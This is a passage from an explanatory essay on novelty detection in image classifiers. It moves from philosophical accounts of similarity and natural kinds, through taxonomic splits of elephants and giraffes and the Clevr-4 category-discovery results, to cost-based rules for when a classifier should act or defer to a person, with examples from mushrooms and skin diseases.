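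| is not a poodle | yes | no | yes |
| is not a beagle | no | yes | yes |
| exists | yes | yes | yes |
| does not exist | no | no | no |

The beagle and the poodle share two predicates, "is a dog" and "exists". The beagle and the truck also share two, "is not a poodle" and "exists". The poodle and the truck share two as well.

The same happens with any number of things. If there are n of them, a predicate that two of them share must be true of both, but it can be true or false of each of the other n − 2. Any two things therefore share exactly

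2^(n−2)

predicates. The same number are true only of the first thing, and the same number only of the second. If we measure similarity as the shared predicates divided by all those true of at least one of the two, the answer is always one third.

Blumson shows that it is hard to write a rule that removes only the predicates that don't seem to name real properties, such as "is not a poodle". Removing predicates that are true of nothing leaves all the counts the same. Keeping only the narrowest predicates, the first three rows of the table, leaves any two things with nothing in common. Banning negative predicates doesn't work either, because "foreign" means "not local" and "local" means "not foreign", and we can't tell by logic which is negative.

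The philosopher David Armstrong proposed a more careful rule, which allows properties joined by "and" but bans "or" and "not". If an animal has the properties "brown" and "dog", then it also has the property "brown dog". But "brown" means the same as "brown, or a brown dog", which joins two properties with "or", so the rule bans "brown". Blumson concludes that under this rule each thing can have only one property, and that any two different things again have nothing in common.

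His own solution is to keep all the predicates but give less weight to broad and mixed ones. Suppose "is a dog" has a weight of 0.8, "is not a poodle" and "is not a beagle" have 0.1 each, the three narrowest predicates have 0.9 each, and "exists" has zero. The predicates true of the beagle, the poodle or both have a total weight of 2.8, and the two dogs share 0.8 of it, a similarity of 0.29. The total for the beagle and the truck is also 2.8, but they share only 0.1, a similarity of 0.04.

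That answer depends on the weights, although it is the one most people would want. If we swap the weights of "is a dog" and "is not a poodle", the two similarities swap as well, and the new weights still satisfy Blumson's conditions. People who build a class tree make the same kind of choice when they include a node for "dog" but none for "not a poodle".

The theorem therefore shows that we need some weighting, but it doesn't show that all weightings are equally good. Watanabe's *Epistemological Relativity* (1986) groups the theorem with a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman about the invented word "grue". In one common version, a thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds first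 examined after that date. Training photographs of dogs are similarly ambiguous, because they fit the label "animal" as well as "dog".

### Similar in what respect?

Goodman also counted shared properties, in an essay from the early 1970s that later appeared in French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (2020). He argues that saying two things are similar is incomplete until we say in what respect, much as "to the left" is incomplete until we say to the left of what. At an airport, a bystander may compare suitcases by shape and colour, the pilot by weight, and the passengers by destination.

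Once we specify how two things are similar, the word "similar" becomes unnecessary. Saying that two suitcases are similar in weighing 20 kilograms just means that both weigh 20 kilograms.

The classes we sort letters into don't follow overall appearance. A printed "a" looks more like "d" than like "A", but readers put "a" and "A" in the same class. Goodman doubts that anyone can say what all the a's have in common, other than being a's.

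Another of his examples matters for any method that builds classes from similar pairs. One disc is half red and half blue, another is half blue and half yellow, and a third is half yellow and half red. Any two discs share a colour, but no colour is on all three. A program that links each image to its nearest neighbours, as Fang and colleagues' does, could still put all three in one cluster.

Goodman thought the meaning of similarity was clear enough to be useful in ordinary situations, where the people involved know which properties matter. The designer of a novelty detector has to supply that knowledge.

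### Classes that support prediction

Willard Van Orman Quine agreed that we can't compare anything without a prior standard of similarity, but he didn't think the standard was arbitrary. In a passage quoted in the encyclopedia article *Natural kind*, he imagines an animal rewarded for responding to a red circle. It will then respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. If all three seemed equally alike, the animal could never form a habit.

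Quine thought that natural selection had probably produced this sense of similarity, to the extent that it fits regularities in nature and helps us predict things. In a passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he adds that people refine it as they grow up and that science eventually replaces it with its own standards. The philosopher Khalidi describes how scientists continue to refine their categories. When they find that a category doesn't match a real division, they revise it until its members share properties that support new generalisations.

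One way to choose between weightings is by how well the resulting classes help us predict. If we learn that a beagle's heart has four chambers, we can expect the same of a poodle. But if we learn something about one thing that isn't a poodle, we can infer almost nothing about other things that aren't poodles. John Stuart Mill made a similar point about white things, which have little in common except being white.

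According to Richard Boyd, the members of a natural kind have a cluster of properties that some mechanism keeps together. For dogs, the mechanism includes common ancestry and interbreeding. No single property is required of every member, so a three-legged dog is still a dog, and we can still predict most of its other features.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) lists several stricter conditions that philosophers have proposed. One is that there can be no smooth transition between two kinds. The chemical elements meet this condition, since a chlorine atom has 17 protons, an argon atom has 18, and no atom has a number in between. Jade does not count as a single kind, for a different reason, because the name covers two distinct minerals.

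The list of elements is surely the best candidate for a label set supplied by nature. Argon is a new element to a detector whose labels stop at chlorine, whatever the designer thinks. But chlorine has two stable isotopes, chlorine-35 and chlorine-37, which differ in their number of neutrons. Some chemists need to tell them apart and others don't, so the designer still has to decide whether to give each isotope its own class.

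### The level at which people name things

Psychologists have looked for a level of detail that people prefer. In 1976, Eleanor Rosch and four colleagues published experiments with nine three-level class trees, such as "furniture", "chair" and "kitchen chair". They asked people to list the attributes of things at each level. People listed few attributes for furniture, many more for chairs, and only slightly more for kitchen chairs than for chairs.

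The middle level also stood out in other tests. People use much the same movements to sit on any chair, but there is no common movement for using furniture in general. The outlines of different chairs overlap substantially. When people named a pictured object, they nearly always used its middle-level name. Rosch and her colleagues called this middle level the basic level.

These results give realists some support, because the preferred level falls where many attributes occur together. But the preferred level also depends on the observer. Participants treated "tree" and "fish" as basic-level names, although the researchers had expected "maple" and "trout" to be at that level. In 1991, James Tanaka and Marjorie Taylor tested dog experts and bird experts, and found that they used specific names about as readily as "dog" or "bird" within their own field but behaved like everyone else outside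 it.

CIFAR-10's "dog" and "cat" are at the level most people would use, while many of ImageNet-1K's dog classes are breeds, a level below. ImageNet-1K also has a class called simply "mushroom". A classifier trained on it could therefore treat an unfamiliar breed of dog as novel and an unfamiliar species of mushroom as known, though a mushroom picker would probably want the opposite.

### Lilies for florists, botanists and vets

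John Dupré holds that nature has real divisions but no single correct set of them, a view he calls promiscuous realism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks the world is complex enough to support many overlapping classifications, and that people choose among them according to their interests.

His example is lilies. Florists sell calla lilies and canna lilies as lilies, but neither belongs to the genus *Lilium*. Botanists also used to include onions and garlic in the lily family, though no florist would call them lilies. Botanists have since moved both to another family.

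A vet needs a different class again. True lilies can cause fatal kidney failure in cats, and so can daylilies, which are more closely related to onions than to true lilies. Calla lilies irritate a cat's mouth but don't cause kidney failure. A detector trained only on true lilies should flag a daylily as novel for a botanist, but a vet would want the daylily put in the same class as the true lilies.

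Dupré's view differs from conventionalism, which holds that people create the divisions instead of finding them. The vet chose to group plants by their effects on cats, but didn't decide what those effects are. If the vet puts daylilies in the safe class, the classification is wrong because daylilies are poisonous to cats.

Designers can write any label they like, but that doesn't ensure that anything will fit it. The philosopher Ian Hacking makes a related point about social categories. People formed the idea of satanic ritual abuse and reported cases of it in Britain in the 1990s, but an investigation found no evidence for any of them.

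Dupré's position gives little help in choosing between two real divisions. Botanists and vets can both defend their ways of classifying plants, so someone still has to decide whom a plant-identification app is for.

### Do species come ready-made?

Philosophers once took biological species to be the best example of natural kinds, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now describes this as somewhat controversial. Members of a species do usually share thousands of features, and biologists can often predict an animal's diet, voice and breeding season from its species alone. Benchmarks such as iNat2021-OSR and Open-Insect rely on this consistency within species.

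Biologists disagree about what a species is. The biological species concept, which Ernst Mayr made popular, defines it as a group of populations that interbreed with one another but not with other groups. The definition works well for most birds and mammals but not for organisms that reproduce without sex, and nobody can test it on fossils.

The phylogenetic species concept instead defines a species as the smallest group that shares an ancestry and differs consistently from all other groups. An ecological species concept defines a species by its way of life and place in the environment.

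All three species concepts would separate lions from zebras. They are more likely to differ on two populations that have lived apart for a long time but can still interbreed, which the phylogenetic concept may count as two species and the biological concept as one. In 2004, Paul-Michael Agapow and colleagues compared published classifications of the same groups of organisms and found 48% more species under the phylogenetic concept. Changing the definition could therefore turn many already discovered animals from known to novel.

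### One African elephant or two?

ImageNet-1K has a class whose WordNet entry gives the names "African elephant" and *Loxodonta africana*. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which assesses species' risk of extinction, long treated all African elephants as one species. In March 2021 it assessed them as two. The savanna elephant kept the name *Loxodonta africana*, and the forest elephant is *Loxodonta cyclotis*.

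So is a forest elephant novel to an ImageNet-1K classifier? It depends on what we take the known class to be.

| Meaning of the known class | Forest elephant treated as part of one species | Forest elephant treated as a separate species |
|---|---|---|
| "African elephant" | known | known |
| *Loxodonta africana* | known | novel |
| anything like the training photographs | depends on the photographs | depends on the photographs |

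Only the middle row changes. The network and its training photographs are the same as before, and the photographs may well include some forest elephants that people had called African elephants. NINCO would exclude the forest elephant from its novel classes, as it did the Sumatran orangutan, because it fits one of the class names.

ImageNet-1K also has a class called "tusker", for animals with prominent tusks. A forest elephant with large tusks fits that class whatever taxonomists decide about its species.

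Long and colleagues complained about a benchmark that treated "African bush elephant" as novel when "African elephant" was known. "Bush elephant" is another name for the savanna elephant, so the animal belongs to a known class under either name. "African forest elephant" would have been the difficult case.

By 2021 the forest elephant was already known to the people who live near it and to scientists, since Paul Matschie had given it a scientific name in 1900. That year the IUCN, which had previously listed African elephants as vulnerable, listed the savanna elephant as endangered and the forest elephant as critically endangered. This made the forest elephant a separate class mainly for people whose work follows the official list, such as conservation planners, while a safari app could still call both African elephants.

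There were good reasons for the split. Forest elephants are smaller than savanna elephants, with rounder ears and straighter tusks, and their DNA is deeply different. These differences occur together, as Boyd's account predicts. But forest and savanna elephants also produce hybrids where their ranges meet. Biologists can measure how much the two species interbreed, but they have to decide how much interbreeding a species boundary can allow.

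### Four giraffes under an old name

In August 2025, the IUCN recognised four species of giraffe: northern, reticulated, Masai and southern. It had previously recognised one species with nine subspecies. The decision drew on genetic studies, differences in the skull, and the places where giraffes live.

For many classifiers, this did not change which giraffes count as novel. ImageNet-1K has no giraffe class, so all giraffes were novel before the decision and still are. COCO, a collection of images for training object detectors, has a single "giraffe" class that covers all four species.

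The change matters for label sets that use scientific names. *Giraffa camelopardalis* used to mean all giraffes but now means only the northern giraffe, which makes up about one in 20 wild giraffes. If a dataset uses that name for photographs from all over Africa, and its maintainers keep the label but adopt the new meaning, the southern giraffe becomes a novel class even though the training set may contain many southern giraffes. Most of the old labels would also be wrong.

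They could instead divide the photographs into four known classes, or rename the old class "giraffe" and leave everything in it. The single class would suit a wildlife park that wants to count giraffes, but not a breeding programme that wants to avoid crossing the species.

### Four ways to sort the same pictures

Elephants and giraffes differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to isolate the effect of sorting by one property rather than another. Vaze, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2023), in *No Representation Rules Them All in Category Discovery*, avoid this problem with computer-generated pictures. Each picture in their dataset, Clevr-4, shows one to ten objects. The objects come in ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, so the same pictures can be sorted into ten classes by shape, texture, colour or number of objects.

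The values are independent of one another and equally likely, so knowing that a picture shows cubes doesn't help predict their colour, texture or number. In CIFAR-100, by contrast, the broad and narrow labels are closely related, since every orchid is a flower.

Suppose four designers each sort the pictures by a different property, and each has labels for five of that property's ten values. For each designer, a random picture has a 1 in 2 chance of belonging to a known class. The chance that it is known to all four is 1 in 16, and so is the chance that it is novel to all four. In the other 87.5% of cases, the designers disagree about whether the picture is novel.

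Vaze and colleagues tested whether existing networks favour one of the four divisions. They took ten networks trained on other images and used the clustering algorithm k-means to sort the Clevr-4 pictures into ten groups, without labels. The table gives the percentage of pictures in the right group for four of the networks, after matching the groups to the classes in the best possible way. Guessing would give about 10%. The masked autoencoder learned by filling in hidden parts of images.

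| Network | Texture | Shape | Colour | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 11.6% | 98.1% | 11.6% | 12.8% |
| CLIP | 12.4% | 78.7% | 12.3% | 17.9% |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K labels | 13.2% | 76.8% | 15.2% | 12.9% |
| Masked autoencoder | 15.1% | 13.5% | 64.7% | 13.9% |

Nine of the ten networks favoured shape, and the masked autoencoder favoured colour. None did well on texture or count. DINOv2 had the best average over the four divisions, at only 33.5%. A better network couldn't fix this, because a single set of groups can't match four unrelated divisions. A network that sorted perfectly by shape would do no better than chance on the other three, for an average of about 33%.

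Learned similarity may not match the distinctions that matter to a designer. DINOv2's features will put a red cube near a blue cube and far from a red torus, which is the wrong grouping for a designer who cares about colour. The same distances may work well for someone with a different purpose.

### The known classes steer the new ones

Clevr-4 was made to study category discovery, in which a system has labels for some classes and must sort the remaining pictures into those classes and new ones. Vaze and colleagues give the example of a supermarket that has labelled its spaghetti and penne. The system should work out that the labels are based on pasta shape and put macaroni and fusilli in separate classes, instead of grouping the packets by colour.

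For each of the four properties, the systems received labels for half of the pictures from five of the ten classes. The other half were left unlabelled and mixed with pictures from the five new classes. The systems also received the total number of classes.

The next table gives accuracy on new classes for three methods, all using a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. The baseline learns features and then clusters them. SimGCD learns features while training a classifier with outputs for both old and new classes. μGCD, the researchers' own method, learns the features before training the classifier and uses a slowly changing copy of the network to supply provisional labels.

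| Method | New textures | New shapes | New colours | New counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 45.3% | 90.5% | 88.5% | 60.1% |
| SimGCD | 40.2% | 97.2% | 95.1% | 53.9% |
| μGCD | 55.5% | 92.1% | 99.2% | 65.2% |

The pictures came from the same dataset each time, but the systems found new colours after learning colours and new shapes after learning shapes, because the known classes determined which property they used. The features a network learned from counts up to five even placed larger numbers of objects in the right order.

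However, these systems learn from altered copies of each picture as well as from labels, and the researchers adjusted the alterations for each task. Randomly changing the colours makes colour classes harder to learn, and heavy cropping makes counts harder to learn because it can remove objects. Whoever chooses the alterations therefore helps choose how the pictures are divided.

A network's earlier training can also lower its accuracy. SimGCD correctly classified 67.6% of all the unlabelled pictures by count when it was trained from scratch, but only 51.3% when it started from DINOv2. For texture, starting from DINOv2 raised the figure from 58.1% to 76.5%. Labels can shift a network that favours shape towards another feature, but they don't always overcome its earlier training.

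### When scoring hides a missed new class

Some of these accuracies may be too high because of how researchers usually score category discovery. A system gives its new groups arbitrary numbers, so the scorer must match groups to classes. The usual method chooses whichever matching makes the most answers correct. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Mismapping in Generalized Category Discovery*, argue that this is a mistake for systems with separate outputs for the old classes, because those outputs already have fixed meanings learned from labelled images.

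Suppose a system has one output for a known bird and another for a new one. It puts 46 pictures of the new bird in the known bird's output and 44 pictures of the known bird in the new bird's output. It gets only 12 pictures right, 7 of the known bird and 5 of the new one. The usual scoring method can swap the meanings of the two outputs and count the other 90 answers as correct instead.

Wang and colleagues keep the meanings of the old outputs fixed and match only the new ones. They found that the usual method had overstated accuracy on new classes by as much as 25.63 percentage points on Herbarium 19, a collection of plant specimens, but by a negligible amount on coarser datasets such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100.

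The error is therefore largest where new classes are most like known ones, which is also where a novelty detector has the most trouble. It could affect the Clevr-4 results for SimGCD and μGCD, since both use classifiers with separate outputs for old classes. Vaze and colleagues noticed that the usual scoring could give a system credit for new classes even when it had assigned nothing to the outputs for new classes. The baseline forms its groups by clustering, so this problem doesn't arise in the same way, and its 88.5% on new colours is more reliable evidence that the known classes influence discovery.

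### How far does "near" depend on the designer?

For Clevr-4, the correct way to divide the pictures into classes depends entirely on the designer. A red cube is similar to a red torus if colour matters and to a blue cube if shape matters, and nothing else about the pictures favours either choice. The same is true of any labels that a designer assigns without regard to the objects' other properties.

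The designer has less influence where many properties vary together. Suppose we record 20 features of two kinds of bird and find that 16 of them reliably separate the two. Any five features a designer chooses must include at least one that separates the birds, since only four don't, and on average four of the five will. So a designer interested in beaks and songs would usually draw the line in the same place as one interested in feathers and eggs.

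Vaze and colleagues' results on real photographs are consistent with this. Using DINOv2's features and no labels, k-means put 67.6% of the birds in the right species, compared with 29.4% for car models and 18.9% for aircraft variants, which can differ in just a few details. An older network, DINO, also did best on birds, with 34.3% against 12.8% for cars and 16.0% for aircraft. Earlier training may explain part of the gap, since DINO was trained on ImageNet, which has dozens of bird species. But the result for birds is far better than the 0.5% expected from guessing among 200 species, and would be much harder to explain if species were only names.

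Even for birds, shared features show where the gaps between groups are, but not which gaps matter. They can separate species, genera and families, and sometimes local populations. Someone who wants to know whether a bird can carry a particular disease may need a class that cuts across all of these, one that groups a species that carries the disease with distant relatives that also carry it and leaves out a sister species that doesn't.

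## How should the boundary be set for a system that must act or ask for help?

Someone who tracks a bird disease and someone who counts species need different classes because they use the answer differently. We could therefore set the boundary by what a system does next. A system that can either act on its own classification or ask a person should ask when acting is likely to go badly, which doesn't always depend on whether the input belongs to a new class.

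### Looking for mistakes instead of new classes

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) argues that a detector should flag the classifier's mistakes, a task it calls failure detection. It points out that most papers on OOD detection give preventing mistakes as their purpose but instead test whether a detector can find inputs from outside the training distribution.

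The paper's example is a classifier that tells apes from bears. When a photograph shows a breed of ape that was missing from the training data, the detector should accept it if the classifier answers "ape" and flag it if the classifier answers "bear". The detector should always flag a photograph of a meerkat, because neither answer is right.

Averly and Chao (2023) state the same rule formally in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*. If f(x) is the classifier's answer for an image x and y is the true class, the detector should accept x when f(x) = y and reject it otherwise. Any answer for an image from a new class is wrong, so the detector should reject all such images.

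Under this rule, a detector should accept an unseen beagle that the classifier correctly labels "dog". If the classifier labels another photograph of the same beagle "cat", the detector should flag that photograph. If the classifier's labels are 100 breeds that don't include beagles, any label it gives a beagle is wrong, so the detector should flag every beagle. The label set still determines which answers are right, but we don't have to decide whether a beagle is new when the label "dog" already fits it.

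The choice of task also affects which detector looks best. Jaeger and colleagues measured the share of errors among the accepted images, averaged over all thresholds. The table gives their results for a Vision Transformer, where lower is better. The last column isn't comparable with the others because every image from a new class counts as an error there.

| Score | BREEDS, familiar subclasses | BREEDS, unseen subclasses | CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as new classes |
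|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.2% | 10.5% | 23.8% |
| Maximum logit | 0.3% | 12.0% | 22.6% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.5% | 15.9% | 21.9% |

The Mahalanobis distance was the best of the three on new classes and the worst on unseen subclasses. Unseen subclasses also caused many errors even though the labels covered them, and a perfect detector of new classes would miss all of those errors. Averly and Chao found that the maximum softmax probability often beat newer methods at detecting misclassified images of known classes, which fits the results on ImageNet-OOD.

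### When people want to find the new class

Failure detection is a poor fit for biologists looking for new species. If a classifier sorts moths by genus and puts an undescribed species in the right genus, a failure detector accepts the answer because it is correct, and nobody examines the moth.

With species labels, any label the classifier gave the new moth would be wrong, so a failure detector should flag it, but it would flag many other errors too. If a classifier got 90% of the known moths in the Barro Colorado test right, a perfect failure detector would flag about 1,800 images of known moths along with the 197 images of species missing from the training data. Only about one flagged image in ten would show a missing species. A perfect detector of new classes would flag only those 197 images.

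People who collect training data also need to distinguish new classes from poor examples of known ones. A blurred photograph of a known species can cause a mistake, but they can't learn from it which class to add to the label set. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of classifiers that can decline to answer, relates them to active learning, where a system selects examples for people to label, and to learning new classes over time.

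A detector of new classes doesn't necessarily isolate discoveries either. *End-to-End Segmentation and Classification of Zooplankton Using Shadowgraphy and Convolutional Neural Networks* describes a project that photographs plankton. Its system responds the same way to a newly encountered species and an oddly shaped piece of debris, so a biologist interested in the species would have to discard the debris.

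Jaeger and colleagues accept that some problems, such as anomaly detection without a classifier, are about finding outliers. They object to papers whose stated aim is to prevent mistakes but whose tests measure something else. A survey for new moths does not have that aim, so it can reasonably test for new classes.

### What does a mistake cost?

Some mistakes hardly matter and others are fatal, but failure detection treats them all alike. A better rule weighs the harm that acting could cause against the burden of asking for help. *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (2026) traces the idea to Chow, who in 1970 derived the trade-off between errors and rejections for a classifier that may decline to answer.

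Let L(a, y) be the loss from taking action a when the true class is y, and let p(y|x) be the probability of y given the input x. The best available action has an expected loss of

R(x) = min over a of Σ p(y|x) · L(a, y)

where the sum runs over the possible classes y. If asking a person costs c, the system should ask when

R(x) > c

Suppose the actions are the labels, with a loss of 0 for a correct label and 1 for any wrong one. The expected loss of choosing the most probable label is then one minus its probability. If c, the loss from asking for help, is 0.1, the system should ask whenever its largest probability is below 0.9. A threshold on the maximum softmax probability is the right rule if all mistakes are equally bad and the probabilities are accurate.

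Suppose that asking for help carries a penalty of 1 and that the penalty for a mistake varies. A camera on a pet door treats an unfamiliar breed as "dog". The door should open for any dog, so the penalty is 0. A foraging app treats an unfamiliar mushroom as edible. The mushroom has a 2% chance of being poisonous, and the penalty for eating a poisonous one is 1,000.

| Case | Expected loss from acting | Cost of asking | Decision |
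|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen breed, treated as "dog" | 0 | 1 | act |
| Unseen mushroom, treated as edible | 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 | 1 | ask |

The breed and the mushroom can each be one hop from a known class, so tree distance can't tell the two cases apart.

The decision also depends on what else the system can do. If the forager can leave the mushroom in the ground and lose only 0.5, that is a smaller loss than asking. For the pet door, a coarser answer such as "dog, unknown breed" is as useful as the exact breed. *SkinFlow* (2026), which tests a model on about 200 skin diseases, similarly argues that doctors don't always need the exact subtype to make a good decision.

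Asking also has risks, because people make mistakes. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) uses a deferral penalty that can vary from case to case and covers experts who receive guidance from an AI system. If the forager's expert wrongly approves one poisonous mushroom in 20, asking adds an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 1. The total expected loss from asking is then 2, still far less than 20.

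### Including novel inputs in the rule

Chow's rule assumes that the true class is one of the known classes. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (Franc, Prusa and Paplham, 2023) extends the rule to inputs that belong to no known class. It assigns a loss of ε₁ to rejecting a known input, ε₂ to giving a novel input a known label, and ε₃ to correctly rejecting a novel input.

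Let r(x) be the expected loss from classifying x if it is known, and let o(x) be the odds that it is novel. If novel inputs make up a share π of the total, and x is g(x) times as common among novel inputs as among known ones, then

o(x) = g(x) · π / (1 − π)

For every unit of probability that x is known, there are o(x) units that it is novel. Acting therefore costs r(x) + o(x) · ε₂ and rejecting costs ε₁ + o(x) · ε₃. Rejecting is cheaper when

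r(x) + (ε₂ − ε₃) · o(x) > ε₁

If there are no novel inputs, o(x) is zero and the rule is the same as Chow's.

Suppose 5% of the mushrooms a forager finds are novel to the app. Treating a novel mushroom as edible has an average loss of 20, asking always has a loss of 1, and r(x) is 0.1. If a photograph is equally common among known and novel mushrooms, o(x) is about 0.053 and the left side is 0.1 + 19 × 0.053, or about 1.1. This is more than 1, so the app should ask. If the photograph is only a tenth as common among novel mushrooms as among known ones, the left side falls to about 0.2 and the app should act.

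Franc and colleagues assume that labelling a novel input always incurs a greater loss than rejecting it. This assumption can fail for the pet door. If its camera uses a breed classifier, an unseen breed is novel, but opening the door has a loss of 0 and asking has a loss of 1. As long as the only novel visitors are other dogs, stronger evidence of novelty is a reason to open the door without asking.

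In the formula, r(x) measures the risk of confusing known classes and o(x) measures the chance of a new one, so failure detection and new-class detection each give only part of the answer. In a synthetic test, Franc and colleagues required each method to accept at least 70% of known inputs and at most 20% of novel ones. A score based only on novelty misclassified 15.7% of the known inputs it accepted, compared with 13.3% for the best combination of both terms. A score based only on the risk of confusion couldn't meet both limits.

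### Rare skin diseases

Medicine offers a realistic test, because a patient may have a disease too rare for a classifier to learn. In *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021) used 14,427 cases from clinics in California and Hawaii, each with up to six photographs. They set the boundary by the amount of data, counting the 26 conditions with at least 100 cases as known and the other 199 as outliers.

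Guha Roy and colleagues divided the rare conditions into separate groups of 68 for training, 66 for tuning and 65 for the final test. Earlier methods had put all the rare training cases into a single outlier class. Guha Roy and colleagues instead gave each of the 68 training conditions its own class and used the sum of their probabilities as the novelty score. Suppose an unfamiliar rash gets a probability of 0.45 for eczema and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.15 for three rare conditions. Its novelty score is 0.55, even though eczema is the most probable single condition.

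They also added a small training penalty for confusing common conditions with rare ones. The last row of the table is for a combination of five networks with different earlier training.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability, no rare cases in training | 72.1% |
| One class for all rare training cases | 75.6% |
| 68 separate classes | 78.3% |
| 68 separate classes and the added penalty | 79.4% |
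| Five networks combined | 83.0% |

Much of the improvement came from having many kinds of rare disease in training. Training with only 17 of the 68 conditions gave an AUROC of 73.1%, barely above the result with none. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant diseases, calls it a strong and demanding assumption that labelled examples of the inputs to reject are available for training.

Dermatologists also rated how dangerous each rare test condition could be if untreated. The combined networks had an AUROC of 89.2% for high-risk conditions, 81.4% for medium-risk ones and 83.3% for low-risk ones. The higher score for high-risk conditions is encouraging, but there were only 64 high-risk cases, and the novelty score doesn't use the danger ratings, so the order could easily be different on other data.

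Guha Roy and colleagues then assigned a penalty of 1 to a wrong diagnosis, whether the condition is common or rare. Declining to diagnose has a penalty of 0.5 if the condition is common and 0 if it is rare. They describe these numbers, which a dermatologist checked, as qualitative approximations.

We can work out what these costs imply for a single patient. The combined networks diagnosed 76.3% of the common conditions correctly, so suppose a diagnosis has a 23.7% chance of being wrong if the condition is common. If q is the chance that it is rare, the system should decline when

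q + 0.237 · (1 − q) > 0.5 · (1 − q)

which happens when q is above about 21%. Now suppose that missing a high-risk condition costs 100 instead of 1. High-risk cases made up 64 of the 937 rare test cases, so missing a rare condition would cost 7.8 on average, and the system should decline when q is above about 3%.

The best boundary also depends on how common rare cases are. On the test set, the total cost was lowest when the system flagged 92% of the rare cases, but rare conditions made up 44% of that set and only 22% of the full collection. A clinic with the lower share should expect more false alarms for each rare case it catches, so it would probably do better to flag fewer patients.

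Later work suggests that the problem remains hard. *Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lai, Lu and colleagues, 2025) trains on patches of skin from the edges of known lesions, so it doesn't need real examples of rare diseases. With 40 known skin conditions and 158 unknown ones, the method reached an AUROC of 73.3%, compared with 71.9% for the best earlier method tested. Its false positive rate was 74.5%. Guha Roy and colleagues used different images, so these figures don't show that the newer method is worse than theirs.

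*Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage* (Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that can accept a diagnosis, send it for review or defer to a specialist. The system's novelty score had an AUROC of only 59.9% on diagnoses outside its four classes. The paper uses this score to audit the system, not to decide which cases to defer.

*Diagnosis by Composition* (2026) tries to identify an unseen disease instead of just flagging it. Its model learns individual findings in medical scans, and radiologists use published criteria to specify which findings make up each disease. The model outperformed every comparison method on two rare diseases absent from training. This approach could reduce how often a system needs help, but only for diseases that somebody has already described.

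### Ambiguous objects and novel ones

A system can also be unsure because an input fits two known classes. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020) gives the example of a handwritten 3 that looks so much like an 8 that nobody can tell the true class from the image.

Aleatoric uncertainty is uncertainty in the data. *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines it as the uncertainty that would remain even with the best possible training. Epistemic uncertainty comes from shortcomings in the model's training or configuration, such as a lack of examples like the input.

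The maximum softmax probability can't separate ambiguous inputs from novel ones. A network trained on digits might give probabilities of 0.5 for "3" and 0.5 for "8" both to a digit that could be either and to a picture of a shirt. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) tests this with Ambiguous-MNIST, a set of digits that each have several plausible labels. The researchers trained networks on a mixture of ambiguous and ordinary digits, then showed them pictures of clothing. The softmax entropy, which is high when the probabilities are evenly spread, overlapped heavily for clothing and ambiguous digits.

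The method also measures feature density, meaning how common similar features were in the training data. An ambiguous digit has high entropy but also high density, because the training data contained many similar digits. Images of clothing have low density, whatever their entropy.

This separation may be harder outside such a simple test. Jaeger and colleagues compared two measures based on repeated predictions with parts of the network randomly switched off. One is supposed to capture uncertainty in the data and the other the model's lack of knowledge, so the second should do better on new classes. When CIFAR-100 supplied the new classes for a CIFAR-10 classifier, the second did slightly worse, with an average error of 22.7% against 22.3%. Neither measure uses feature density, so the result isn't direct evidence against that method.

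The difference matters because the system needs different help in each case. Suppose a classifier has classes for violins and violas, and a photograph shows an instrument that could be either. The system should ask for the instrument's length, or for a photograph with a ruler beside it. If the instrument is a lute and the classifier has no class for lutes, its length won't help. The system should ask what the instrument is, and its designer might then want to add a class.

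Letting a classifier return a set of labels is one way for a system to ask for the right help. *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026) describes systems that can give one label, give several or defer to a person. If a set contained "violin" and "viola", the system would ask for a measurement, while an empty set can indicate that no known class has enough support. The paper also warns that out-of-distribution (OOD) scores may confuse difficult examples of known classes with novel inputs, which would lead the system to ask for the wrong help.

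The cost rule still applies to ambiguous inputs. If a mushroom could be either of two edible species, the forager can eat it without asking. If one of the two is poisonous, the app should ask for a photograph of the gills or the base of the stem, provided that the photograph could show which species it is.

### Unknown costs and hidden dangers

Designers often don't know in advance how much weight to give each kind of error. Franc and colleagues note that these weights are hard to set because the losses may not share a unit, as when one is a patient's health and another is a doctor's time. A designer can instead limit how many known inputs the system may reject and how many novel ones it may accept. This avoids converting the losses to a common unit, but the designer still has to decide how many missed cases are tolerable.

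Rough estimates of the losses are sometimes enough. If the chance of poison is 2% and asking has a loss of 1, asking is justified whenever the loss from poisoning is above 50, so it makes no difference whether that loss is 1,000 or 10,000. The probability can be harder to estimate, especially for novel classes, which by definition have no examples in the training data.

A single label can cover both harmless and dangerous things, as ImageNet-1K's "mushroom" does. Suppose an app classifies 10,000 mushrooms that it can't tell apart, and five are poisonous. Treating them all as edible would give a total loss of 5,000 (1,000 per poisonous mushroom), while asking about every one would give a loss of 10,000 (1 per question). Under the rule, the app therefore acts every time and misses all five. An app that could identify those five would ask only five times, for a total loss of 5.

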